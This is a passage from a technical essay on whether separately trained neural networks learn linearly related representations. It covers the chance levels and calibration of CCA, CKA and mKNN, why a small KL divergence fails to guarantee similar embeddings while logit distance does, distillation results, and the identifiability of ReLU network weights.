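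One finding by Kornblith and colleagues matches the theory more specifically, although they were not testing it. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the layer before the output had 64 units, but two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the number of classes. This is close to the theoretical limit, since the extended theorem of Marconato and colleagues can guarantee a match between ten-class classifiers in at most nine dimensions. A competing explanation is that a network trained to separate ten classes may put most of its variance into the directions that separate them, and the analysis looked for agreement mainly in high-variance directions.

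### How unrelated representations can score highly

Suppose two networks have unrelated 500-dimensional representations, and we compare them on 800 inputs. After centring, each column of activations is a list of 800 numbers that sum to zero, so all the columns lie in a 799-dimensional space. The weighted sums of each network's columns fill a 500-dimensional subspace of that space, and two such subspaces must overlap in at least 500 + 500 − 799 = 201 dimensions. Any list of numbers in the overlap can be formed as a weighted sum of either network's columns, so at least 201 of the 500 canonical correlations are exactly 1. The mean correlation is therefore at least 0.40, even if the other 299 are 0.

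The other measures have chance levels too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows roughly with d/n, the ratio of dimensions to inputs, and that the expected mKNN overlap of unrelated representations is k/(n − 1). The table below gives approximate chance scores for two unrelated 500-dimensional representations whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance.

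| | 800 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| mKNN with k = 10 | 0.013 | 0.0002 |

In real networks the chance level of CKA is usually lower than this, because a few directions account for most of the variance and the representation behaves as if it had fewer dimensions. The chance level of CCA does not fall in this way, because CCA counts every direction equally. This is one reason Roeder and colleagues discarded low-variance directions before comparing the GPT-2 models. They also used many inputs. If each sentence supplied 20 tokens, they had about 40,000 vectors for at most 768 components, and chance alone would give a mean correlation of at most about 0.14. Tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, but chance is unlikely to explain why the last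 layers were more similar than the earlier ones.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA can approach 1 even for random matrices when there are more features than samples. It recommends a debiased version, which can take negative values. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10,000 images, but the version most sensitive to small distances needed 30,000.

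CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA. This happens because CKA weights directions by variance, and most of the variance is then noise.

### Earlier criticism of CCA and CKA

CKA soon became a standard tool. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) used it because it had succeeded at matching layers, and estimated it from small batches of data to make it practical for large networks.

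A year later, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examined whether the measures respond to differences that matter and ignore those that do not. It compared copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, using a version of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer in its own copy. CKA did better on this test.

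CKA did worse when Ding and colleagues deliberately damaged a representation. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two networks trained from different seeds. They also trained a probe to detect whether a sentence was positive or negative. It was right 80% of the time on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

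| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. It was the best compromise in these tests and did consistently well in the larger benchmark that followed. Two networks can have high CKA and still differ in low-variance directions, which can contain information that a probe needs, so high CKA does not guarantee that a probe trained on one network will work on the other.

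The test with different seeds is also flawed, because it counts a measure as faulty if the measure shows that retrained networks differ, and whether they differ is what we want to find out. Ding and colleagues acknowledged that their initial intuitions needed refining, and their benchmark instead tests whether a measure's distances track differences in behaviour, such as the accuracy of probes or performance on unfamiliar data. A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), checks measures against differences in predictions and against groups of models designed to be similar within each group and different between groups.

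Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 and 2023 that moving a subset of the data points can greatly change CKA. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, they could alter a network to raise or lower its CKA score arbitrarily without changing its behaviour.

### The 2026 calibration study

Studies of convergence often report that larger models are more similar to one another. Gröger and colleagues identified two ways in which size alone can produce this trend.

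One is the width of the representations. With the number of inputs fixed, wider representations have a higher CKA by chance, as in the example above. Width also inflates CKA between representations that really are related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs whose true CKA can be set to, say, 0.25, and prove that the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows.

The other is depth. Researchers often do not know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for deeper models even if no layers are related. Gröger and colleagues increased the number of layers from 2 to 128 in a simulation with unrelated random data, and the highest CKA rose steadily.

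Their remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that its activations for one input are paired with the other model's activations for a different input. This destroys any real correspondence but keeps each representation's width and variance. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times gives a distribution of chance scores, and roughly the 95th percentile of that distribution becomes the threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

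calibrated score = max((raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle is applied to all layers at once and the maximum is taken again, so the threshold accounts for having many layers to choose from. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

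In tests on data with known answers, the method scored unrelated data above zero no more than about 5% of the time, as intended, and still detected real signals. For random networks that shared only their inputs, raw CKA rose with network width, while calibrated CKA was zero.

They then repeated a well-known test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, comparing language models with vision models on 1,024 images and their captions. The theorem does not apply here because the language and vision models do not predict the same labels, but the test shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from fewer models than the other figures.

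| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The upward trend also disappeared under SVCCA, but remained under two other measures based on neighbours. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance under both CKA and mKNN, so calibration removed most of the trend in CKA but not the similarity itself. Under a version of CKA that responds only to very small distances, most pairs were no more similar than chance. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models are increasingly similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

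Shi and colleagues dispute part of this, arguing that the downward correction can come from calibrating a maximum over layers. The threshold depends heavily on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers that match best, and chance scores rise with a representation's effective dimension. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from features of each model alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

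They also point out that mKNN scores can depend on the number of inputs. If k stays at 10 while the number of inputs grows, each input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the score measures agreement at a finer scale and can fall even though the models have not changed. In some of their experiments, the score stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Calibration does not remove this dependence on the number of inputs, so mKNN scores from evaluation sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

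### What a score can say about premise 5

The best evidence for premise 5 would be a high CCA score between the last layers of models with the same labels, computed on many more inputs than dimensions and well above the score for shuffled inputs. Another good test is to fit a linear map on some inputs and check it on others, because a map that fits only by chance will fail on new inputs. Roeder's experiments come closest to this standard and support the claim that last layers become approximately linearly related.

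The much larger body of results with CKA and mKNN is harder to use, because two networks can be perfectly linearly equivalent and still score low on either measure. A high score often shows more agreement than the theorem predicts, since the theorem does not generally require networks to share distances or neighbours. If networks reliably agree on neighbours, as the calibration study suggests, that agreement may need an explanation other than equal predictions, except in models whose architecture already restricts the linear map to a rotation.

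No similarity score can show that equal predictions cause networks to learn similar representations. The theory implies that pairs of models with closer output distributions should have more similar representations, and testing this requires measuring the distance between their outputs as well as the similarity of their representations.

An average similarity score also doesn't show which probes would transfer from one network to the other. A mean CCA of 0.8 in 500 dimensions could mean that all 500 correlations are 0.8, in which case every probe would transfer with some error. It could also mean that 400 correlations are 1 and 100 are 0, in which case probes that use only the 400 dimensions would transfer perfectly and a probe that relied on the other 100 would not transfer at all.

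## Does the theorem survive when two models are only nearly equal?

The theorem applies to models that give exactly the same probabilities, and separately trained networks never do. The explanation therefore depends on premise 3, that near-equality is enough. Nielsen and colleagues pointed out in their 2024 workshop paper that even nearly optimal losses do not guarantee similar representations. They attributed this to an underappreciated difference between loss and likelihood.

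The loss on an example depends only on the probability of the correct label, while the theorem uses the probabilities of all the labels. Suppose two classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 99% for a picture of a cat. Their losses on it are equal, but one may give most of the remaining 1% to "dog" and the other to "truck".

### How a small disagreement enters the proof

The proof of the theorem set the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities equal. If the models disagree slightly, each log-ratio differs by some amount. Write the M differences for an input x as a vector e(x), so that

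Lᵀ f(x) − L′ᵀ f′(x) = e(x).

Solving for the second model's embedding as before gives

f′(x) = A f(x) − (L′ᵀ)⁻¹ e(x).

The second embedding is now a linear function of the first plus an error. The error depends on how much the log-ratios differ and on how much the inverse matrix magnifies that difference. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* proves a version of this equation in which each log-ratio is first divided by its standard deviation across inputs.

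KL divergence can be small even when the log-ratios differ greatly, because it weights each label's disagreement by the label's probability. Nielsen and colleagues show this with two outcomes in their 2026 paper on logit distance. Suppose one model gives an outcome a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a million. The log-ratios differ by about 6.9, but the KL divergence from the first model to the second is only 0.006. If the probabilities are instead one in a million and one in a trillion, the log-ratio difference doubles to 13.8, while the KL divergence falls to 0.000013.

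### Tiny KL divergence, unrelated embeddings

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* turns this weakness into a proof that no KL divergence above zero, however small, guarantees similar representations. The construction has four steps:

1. Start with a model whose unembeddings all have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's embedding lies closest in angle to the unembedding of one label, which is the model's prediction, so the inputs form one cluster per label.
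2. Make a second model by permuting the unembeddings among the labels. Move each cluster along with its label, keeping its embeddings at the same length and at the same angle to the label's unembedding.
3. Choose a permutation for which no linear map takes the first model's embeddings to the second's.
4. Lengthen the unembeddings of both models, leaving the embeddings where they are.

As ρ grows, both models give nearly all the probability for each input to the same label, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The embeddings do not change, so they remain just as far from linear equivalence.

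An example with four labels in two dimensions shows this. Each label has one input, with the embedding given below, and the label's unembedding is ρ times that embedding.

| Label | Embedding in Model 1 | Embedding in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| d | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In Model 1, a and c are opposite each other, and any linear map would keep them opposite. In Model 2 they are at right angles, so no linear map relates the two models. Increasing ρ from 1 to 10 raises the probability each model gives the correct label from 53% to 99.99% and lowers the KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.0005. The two canonical correlations stay at 1 and 0, so the mean CCA stays at 0.5.

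In the same example, one linear probe works in both models and another works only in Model 1, even though the models make almost identical predictions. In Model 1, adding the two coordinates gives 1 for labels a and b and −1 for c and d, so a linear probe separates the two groups perfectly. In Model 2, the midpoint between a and b is the same as the midpoint between c and d, so no linear probe can separate the two groups. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first separates a and d from b and c in both models.

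The researchers simulated a more extreme pair, with these results:

| Length ρ of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude while the embeddings stay almost completely uncorrelated.

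A corollary shows that if every input in a training dataset has only one correct label, two models can both have cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are far from linearly equivalent. In this case there is also no optimal model to which the exact theorem could apply, because the softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so no network reaches zero loss.

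### A trained pair on CIFAR-10

To see whether something similar happens in practice, the same researchers trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to classify CIFAR-10 images using two-dimensional embeddings. Ten classes provide enough labels for the diversity condition in two dimensions. The images formed one cluster per class, and some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run. Other neighbours changed between runs. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another.

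These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean CCA was only 0.55. For comparison, a classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30.

The pair resembles the construction because clusters have changed places, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 in either direction, nearly as large as their losses. The pair therefore shows that models with equal losses can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal distributions can. If anything, it counts against premise 1, that good models approach the same distribution, at least for models of this quality. Such rearrangements are probably also more likely in two dimensions, where ten clusters share a plane and each has room for only a few neighbours.

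### Distances that do give guarantees

A small distance between two models' distributions can guarantee similar representations only if the distance takes account of unlikely labels. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* proposes the log-likelihood variance distance, which compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities. For each label, it rescales each model's log-probabilities, subtracts one model's from the other's and measures how much the difference varies across inputs. A constant difference does not count, since it would only shift the embeddings. The distance also makes the same comparison with inputs and labels exchanged, and takes the largest value. Two further terms, with a very small weight, compare the models' scales, so that the distance is zero only when the distributions are equal.

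If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768. In the simulated pair above, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence went to zero, so it correctly showed that the models were different. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55, much too large for the bound to be informative.

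The logit distance of Nielsen and colleagues is simpler. For each input, they subtract each model's average logit from its logits, then sum the squared differences between the two models over all labels. The distance is the square root of this sum's average over inputs. Every label counts equally, however unlikely it is. The distance is zero exactly when the two models' distributions are equal, and it gives guarantees for mean CCA, linear probes, and a new measure of dissimilarity.

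**Mean CCA.** If d is the logit distance, then

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (M v),

where v is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the M directions open to them. The bound applies to the embeddings and also to the unembeddings. It weakens as v shrinks, which makes it a graded version of the diversity condition. For the smallest GPT-2, whose last layer appears to use only 757 of its 768 dimensions, v would be practically zero and the bound would be useless.

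A finer version avoids this problem. Let v₁, v₂, … be the variances in all M directions, from largest to smallest, and let r₁, r₂, … be the canonical correlations in the same order. Then

(1 − r₁²) v₁ + (1 − r₂²) v₂ + … + (1 − r_M²) v_M ≤ d².

Suppose two directions have variances 100 and 1, and d² is 1. The larger correlation must be at least 0.995, but the smaller one can be 0. So if k dimensions have a large effect on the logits, a small logit distance guarantees that the models agree on k dimensions, but it may guarantee nothing about the rest.

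This version also allows the models to have different widths. A model with fewer than M dimensions has no correlations for the missing ones, so its squared logit distance from the wider model is at least the sum of the wider model's smallest logit variances, one for each missing dimension. A 768-dimensional model can have logits close to those of a 1,600-dimensional model only if the wider model's logits vary little in 832 of their directions.

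**Distance from the equivalence class.** CCA treats embeddings and unembeddings separately, and this can be misleading. Nielsen and colleagues rotate one model's embeddings by 45 degrees and its unembeddings by 45 degrees the other way. Mean CCA with the original model is 1 for both, but the new model predicts different labels. Their alternative measure uses the matrix from the proof of the theorem. It computes A from the unembeddings of M + 1 labels, checks how well A maps one model's embeddings to the other's, and averages the squared error over every possible choice of labels. The result is zero exactly when the two models are in the same equivalence class, and its square root is at most

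√(2M / (K − 1)) · d / σ,

where K is the number of labels and σ measures how close the worst choice of unembedding differences comes to being linearly dependent. This could be a serious weakness for language models. If two tokens have nearly identical unembeddings, the difference between them is nearly zero, and so is σ.

Suppose a linear probe followed by a softmax reproduces the probabilities of some concept exactly from the first model's embeddings. Then the best such probe on the second model has a KL divergence from the concept's probabilities of at most ½ c² d². If the first model's unembeddings span the space, any probe vector is a weighted sum of them, and c is large if the weights have to be large. The proof applies the same weights to the second model's unembeddings, so it also shows how to convert the probe. Probes that line up with differences between output labels should convert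 well, but the guarantee is much weaker for a probe for something that hardly affects the output.

### Can a small KL divergence guarantee a small logit distance?

Training lowers KL divergence, not logit distance, so the explanation has to connect the two. The connection is good in one direction. Models with similar logits have similar predictions, because the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence.

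For the other direction, Nielsen and colleagues assume that neither model ever gives a label a probability below some number τ. This is equivalent to assuming that the embeddings and unembeddings have limited length, so it rules out step 4 of the construction, where the unembeddings grow without limit. They prove that, for τ below one third,

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

Any real network satisfies the assumption for some τ, and as the KL divergence goes to zero, the logit distance has to follow. However, the factor in front is enormous for a language model. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so τ cannot be larger than 1/50,257. The logarithm of that is about −10.8, and the factor is

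4 × 10.8² × 50,257, or about 24 million.

Even this is far too favourable, because a model with so large a τ would have to give every token the same probability after every text. A token whose logit is 23 below the highest has a probability of at most about one in ten billion. With τ at one in ten billion, the factor is about 21 trillion, so for two models with a KL divergence of 0.01, the bound allows a squared logit distance of about 200 billion. But with this τ, every log-probability lies between −23 and 0, so the squared distance cannot exceed about 27 million. The bound is thousands of times larger than the largest possible squared distance, so it gives no information. Nielsen and colleagues likewise conclude that it provides no meaningful control in practice.

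A better proof would not improve the bound much, because any valid bound must have a factor that grows roughly like 1/τ. If one model gives an outcome a probability of 2τ and the other gives it τ, the log-ratio differs by at least log 2, but the KL divergence is less than 1.4τ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, has the same problem.

### Distillation as a test

In distillation, researchers train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. The usual method minimizes the KL divergence between them. Nielsen and colleagues compared this with minimizing the squared logit distance, and with a variant that uses absolute differences instead of squares. They used three datasets:

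- Synth, an artificial problem in which seven classes lie along intertwined spirals. The representations have two dimensions.
- CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes. The representations have 50 dimensions, and the students are smaller networks than the teachers.
- SUB, generated pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The representations have ten dimensions, and the teachers learned to predict the attributes as well as the classes.

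The table compares students trained on KL divergence with students trained on squared logit distance. Each figure is an average over five teachers, with five students per teacher. "Attribute accuracy" is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the bird's attribute.

| Dataset | Student trained on | KL divergence from teacher | Mean CCA with teacher | Label accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
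| Synth | KL | 0.046 | 0.58 | 99.9% | – |
| Synth | Logits | 0.0017 | 0.999 | 99.9% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 1.29 | 0.52 | 48.0% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 1.32 | 0.76 | 49.3% | – |
| SUB | KL | 0.65 | 0.42 | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| SUB | Logits | 0.17 | 0.99 | 91.9% | 72.4% |

On SUB, students trained on KL divergence classified the birds slightly better than their teachers, which had a label accuracy of 91.5%. But a linear probe identified the attribute in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 92.3% for the teachers and 3% for guessing. Checking label accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The variant with absolute differences did slightly better than the squared version, at 74.7%.

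The researchers also varied the number of dimensions in the student on SUB. Students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's label accuracy with only three dimensions, while those trained on logits needed at least six. Predicting the most likely class apparently takes only part of the teacher's representation, so training on KL divergence does little to make the student copy the rest.

On Synth and SUB, the students trained on logits also ended with a much lower KL divergence, so their representations may be more similar partly because their distributions are closer by any standard. That cannot explain the result on CIFAR-100, where the KL students were slightly closer to the teacher in KL divergence but the logit students had much more similar representations, as the theory predicts. However, a KL divergence of 1.3 is not small, so this comparison does not test what happens near equality.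 Among the trained networks, the best example of near equality is the KL student on Synth, which has a KL divergence of only 0.046 from its teacher and a mean CCA of 0.58. Its task has two dimensions and almost no uncertainty about the labels, much like the construction.

Training on KL divergence still preserved part of the linear structure, even where the theory does not guarantee this. The KL students reached a mean CCA of 0.52 with their teachers, whereas two unrelated networks would reach at most about 0.07 with 50 dimensions and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100.

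These experiments matter for ordinary training because cross-entropy is a form of KL training, with the data as the teacher. Ordinary training can't minimize the logit distance to real data, because the data have labels but no logits. Two networks trained separately on the same data are therefore trained more like the KL students than the logit students.

### Are these only worst cases?

The construction proves that dissimilar models with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. The simulation in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* gives some evidence that training is less likely to produce them in wider networks. The researchers trained small networks on points in a plane, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, and varied the width of the hidden layers from 16 to 256 units. They ran twenty seeds for each setting and kept the networks with an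 accuracy above 90%. As width increased, the networks became closer in log-likelihood variance distance, the distance varied less from pair to pair, and the representations became more similar. Smaller distances and more similar representations went together even where the distance was too large for the guarantee to apply, so the relationship seems to hold beyond the range the proof covers.

This supports the explanation in the one setting tested, which used two-dimensional representations and simple artificial data. It does not show why wider networks come closer. The architecture or training might favour similar solutions, in which case equal predictions would be only part of the explanation.

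The data can also make the worst cases harder to reach, because the construction assumes that every input has one clear label. Suppose the example with labels a, b, c and d also included an input that is equally likely to be a or b. Model 1 can represent it with an embedding halfway between the unembeddings of a and b. In Model 2 those unembeddings point in opposite directions, so any embedding that gives a and b equal logits gives c or d a logit at least as high. Model 2 therefore does best by giving all four labels 25%. If Model 1 is confident that the label is a or b, the KL divergence on this input is then about 0.69. If a tenth of all inputs were like this, the average KL divergence could not fall much below 0.07, however long the unembeddings became.

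Language has much of this uncertainty, since many texts could continue in several ways. A small KL divergence between two language models therefore fixes many log-ratios between plausible tokens, and each model uses the same unembeddings for every text. But uncertainty does not always help. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models with eight labels, where some inputs are split evenly between labels 5 and 6 and others between 7 and 8. Exchanging the unembeddings within each pair leaves the embeddings identical and the KL divergence at only 0.002, but the mean CCA between the unembeddings is 0.67. The exchange barely changes the predictions because the splits are even. If the splits varied across inputs, with some at 70 to 30, for example, it would raise the KL divergence. And as the 2025 paper points out, often only a few tokens are plausible at a given point in a text, so tens of thousands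 of others have almost no weight in the KL divergence.

### What is left of premise 3

Premise 3 fails if "almost agree" means a small KL divergence. The premise holds if the phrase means a small logit distance, subject to the variances and other constants in the bounds. But the argument then needs a stronger version of premise 1, in which good models come to agree on the logits of unlikely labels as well as likely ones.

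The usual argument for premise 1 does not establish that. Cross-entropy training adjusts each logit in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the observed outcome. For a wrong token with a probability of one in ten billion, that difference is one ten-billionth, so training on this text hardly changes the token's logit directly. Two networks might still give the token similar logits, because each network computes all 50,257 of its logits from a single vector of a few hundred numbers, and the token is likely after some other texts. Whether this is enough to make their logits nearly equal is an empirical question.

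Nielsen and colleagues accept that networks trained with cross-entropy often have linearly similar representations, and suggest that something else, such as the early course of training, may contribute to the similarity. They leave experiments on language models to future work. The most useful experiment for premise 3 would measure the logit distance between language models trained from different seeds and check whether the closest pairs also have the most similar last layers. If the logits of unlikely tokens differed widely while the last layers matched, the bounds would not explain the match.

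## Does the theory say anything about hidden layers?

Premise 4 holds only if the theory also covers hidden layers, but the proof of the basic theorem does not apply to them. The proof relies on each logit being an inner product between the embedding and a fixed vector for the label. A hidden layer affects the logits only through later layers, which can undo a change made in it.

### A matrix between two layers

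A network without nonlinearities shows the problem most simply. Let W₁ map an input x to the hidden representation h = W₁x, and let W₂ map h to the output. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ by QW₁ and replace W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output is then

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

exactly as before, but the hidden representation of every input has changed from h to Qh.

This is no more freedom than the last layer has, since an invertible linear map still connects the two representations. But a hidden layer can also hold information that the output does not use, as Sevetlidis showed for classifiers. For example, if one network's hidden layer is (x₁, 0), another's is (x₁, x₂), and both outputs depend only on x₁, then no linear map turns the first representation into the second.

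In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found every way a two-layer linear network can minimize squared error on its training data. They divided these solutions into four overlapping types, according to what else each solution minimizes. For each type, they asked whether the training data determine the similarity matrix, which lists the inner products between the hidden representations of all pairs of inputs.

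| What the solution minimizes besides training error | Do the data determine the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| The size of the hidden activations and the output weights | Yes |
| The size of all the weights | Yes |

In the first two types, the hidden layer is almost arbitrary. For a task in which the network learned the positions of items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. In the last two types, the representation is unique up to rotation and reflection.

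They then moved at random through solutions of each type and applied standard tools for comparing networks. The results depended more on the type of solution than on the function:

- A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, even though the network's output had not changed.
- Correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably when one of the networks was of an unconstrained type. They were constant between networks of the constrained types, but imperfect between the two constrained types even when both networks computed the same function.
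- Linear regression from one hidden layer to another worked well when the source was an unconstrained network, because such a network also represents irrelevant inputs. Regression in the other direction worked worst.

The information may still be present even when the decoder fails. Any information the output depends on is always linearly decodable, because the output weights decode it. But the decoder has to be refitted for each network, and information the output doesn't depend on may be absent.

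The expected harm from noise in the inputs and the performance on new data both depend only on the overall map W₂W₁, so neither changes with how that map is divided between the layers. But the harm from noise in the weights depends on the sizes of the hidden activations and the output weights, and only the third type of solution minimizes it. Robustness to noise in the weights would therefore be a reason for networks to have similar hidden layers, while computing the same function would not.

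Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST. They changed the hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every training image. This preserves only the most likely label, a much weaker condition than the equal probabilities the theorem requires. However, they could scramble the similarity matrix while preserving the function exactly, for example by adding neurons with zero outgoing weights, or by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

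### What a ReLU lets through

The last two changes need spare neurons. Without them, a nonlinearity greatly reduces the freedom. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. To insert a matrix A before a ReLU layer and undo it afterwards, we need a matrix B for which

ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z.

The next layer can then absorb B⁻¹. Godfrey and colleagues introduced this condition in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that, for ReLU, the only matrices that meet it are those that permute the neurons and scale each one by a positive number.

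Tripling a number before a ReLU triples the result, so scaling a neuron by a positive number before the ReLU is equivalent to scaling it afterward. Mixing two neurons before the ReLU can't be reproduced by applying a matrix B afterward, because the ReLU has already discarded information. For example, the ReLU turns both z = (1, −1) and z = (1, −2) into (1, 0). Applying the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) first, which rotates the vectors by 45 degrees and stretches them, turns them into (2, 0) and (3, −1). The ReLU then gives (2, 0) and (3, 0), and no matrix B can turn (1, 0) into both.

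If the hidden layers of two networks could differ only by permutation and scaling, they would be more alike than the basic theorem guarantees for last layers. Each neuron in one network would have a counterpart in the other whose activation was a fixed multiple of its own.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, showed that no sufficiently smooth transformation of the weights other than permutation and scaling preserves the function of every network with a given architecture. Their result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. In a convolutional layer, the permutation and scaling apply to whole channels, because the same filter operates at every position in the image. For a particular network, other changes to the weights may also preserve the function. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing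 weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

### When the function determines the weights

A network is identifiable in this setting if every network with the same architecture and the same function has the same weights, up to permutation and positive scaling. The function then also determines the network's hidden activations, up to the same permutation and scaling. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that identifiable networks exist for every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide. Any sufficiently small change to the weights of the networks they construct gives another identifiable network.

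"Most" in the title refers to architectures, not to weight settings. Grillo and Montúfar also found whole regions of weights in which no neuron is superfluous but the network's function still does not determine the weights.

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out exactly which networks are identifiable in one family. These networks have two hidden layers, and the first is no wider than the input. Apart from degenerate settings of the weights, identifiability fails only in three cases:

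1. A neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. It never fires, because its inputs are never negative.
2. Such a neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always on, so its ReLU has no effect. Several neurons of this kind can be partly mixed with one another, as in a linear network.
3. Every neuron in the second layer has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all its other weights and its bias are negative. The second layer then hides the point at which that first-layer neuron switches on.

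A network of two neurons in sequence shows how the third case works. In one version, the first neuron computes ReLU(x), and the second subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU. The output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with x. In another version, the first neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), and the second subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. The two versions give the same output as each other for every x. But at x = 0.5 the first neuron's activation is 0.5 in the first version and 0 in the second, so even the set of inputs that activate it differs.

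These exceptions become rare as the layers widen. Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the share of weight settings in a ball around zero that give an identifiable network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 37.5% and 77%, and with ten it is between 99.0% and 99.5%. Training does not pick weights at random from this ball, so the share among trained networks could differ.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved that the result cannot be extended to deep networks by checking two layers at a time. They constructed three successive ReLU layers in which the first two together are identifiable and so are the last two, but all three together are not. Identifying the last two layers requires seeing how they respond to all possible inputs, and the first layer may never produce the inputs needed to identify them.

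These theorems also require two networks to compute exactly the same function over the whole input space, or at least a solid region of it, but training constrains their outputs only on data. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so two networks can agree on every photograph and still differ elsewhere.

The networks must also share an architecture. Two deep ReLU networks with entirely different architectures can compute the same function, and Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a complete set of rules for turning one such network into another. Some of the rules rewrite three or more layers at once. The basic theorem, by contrast, allows any design for everything before the last layer.

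### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

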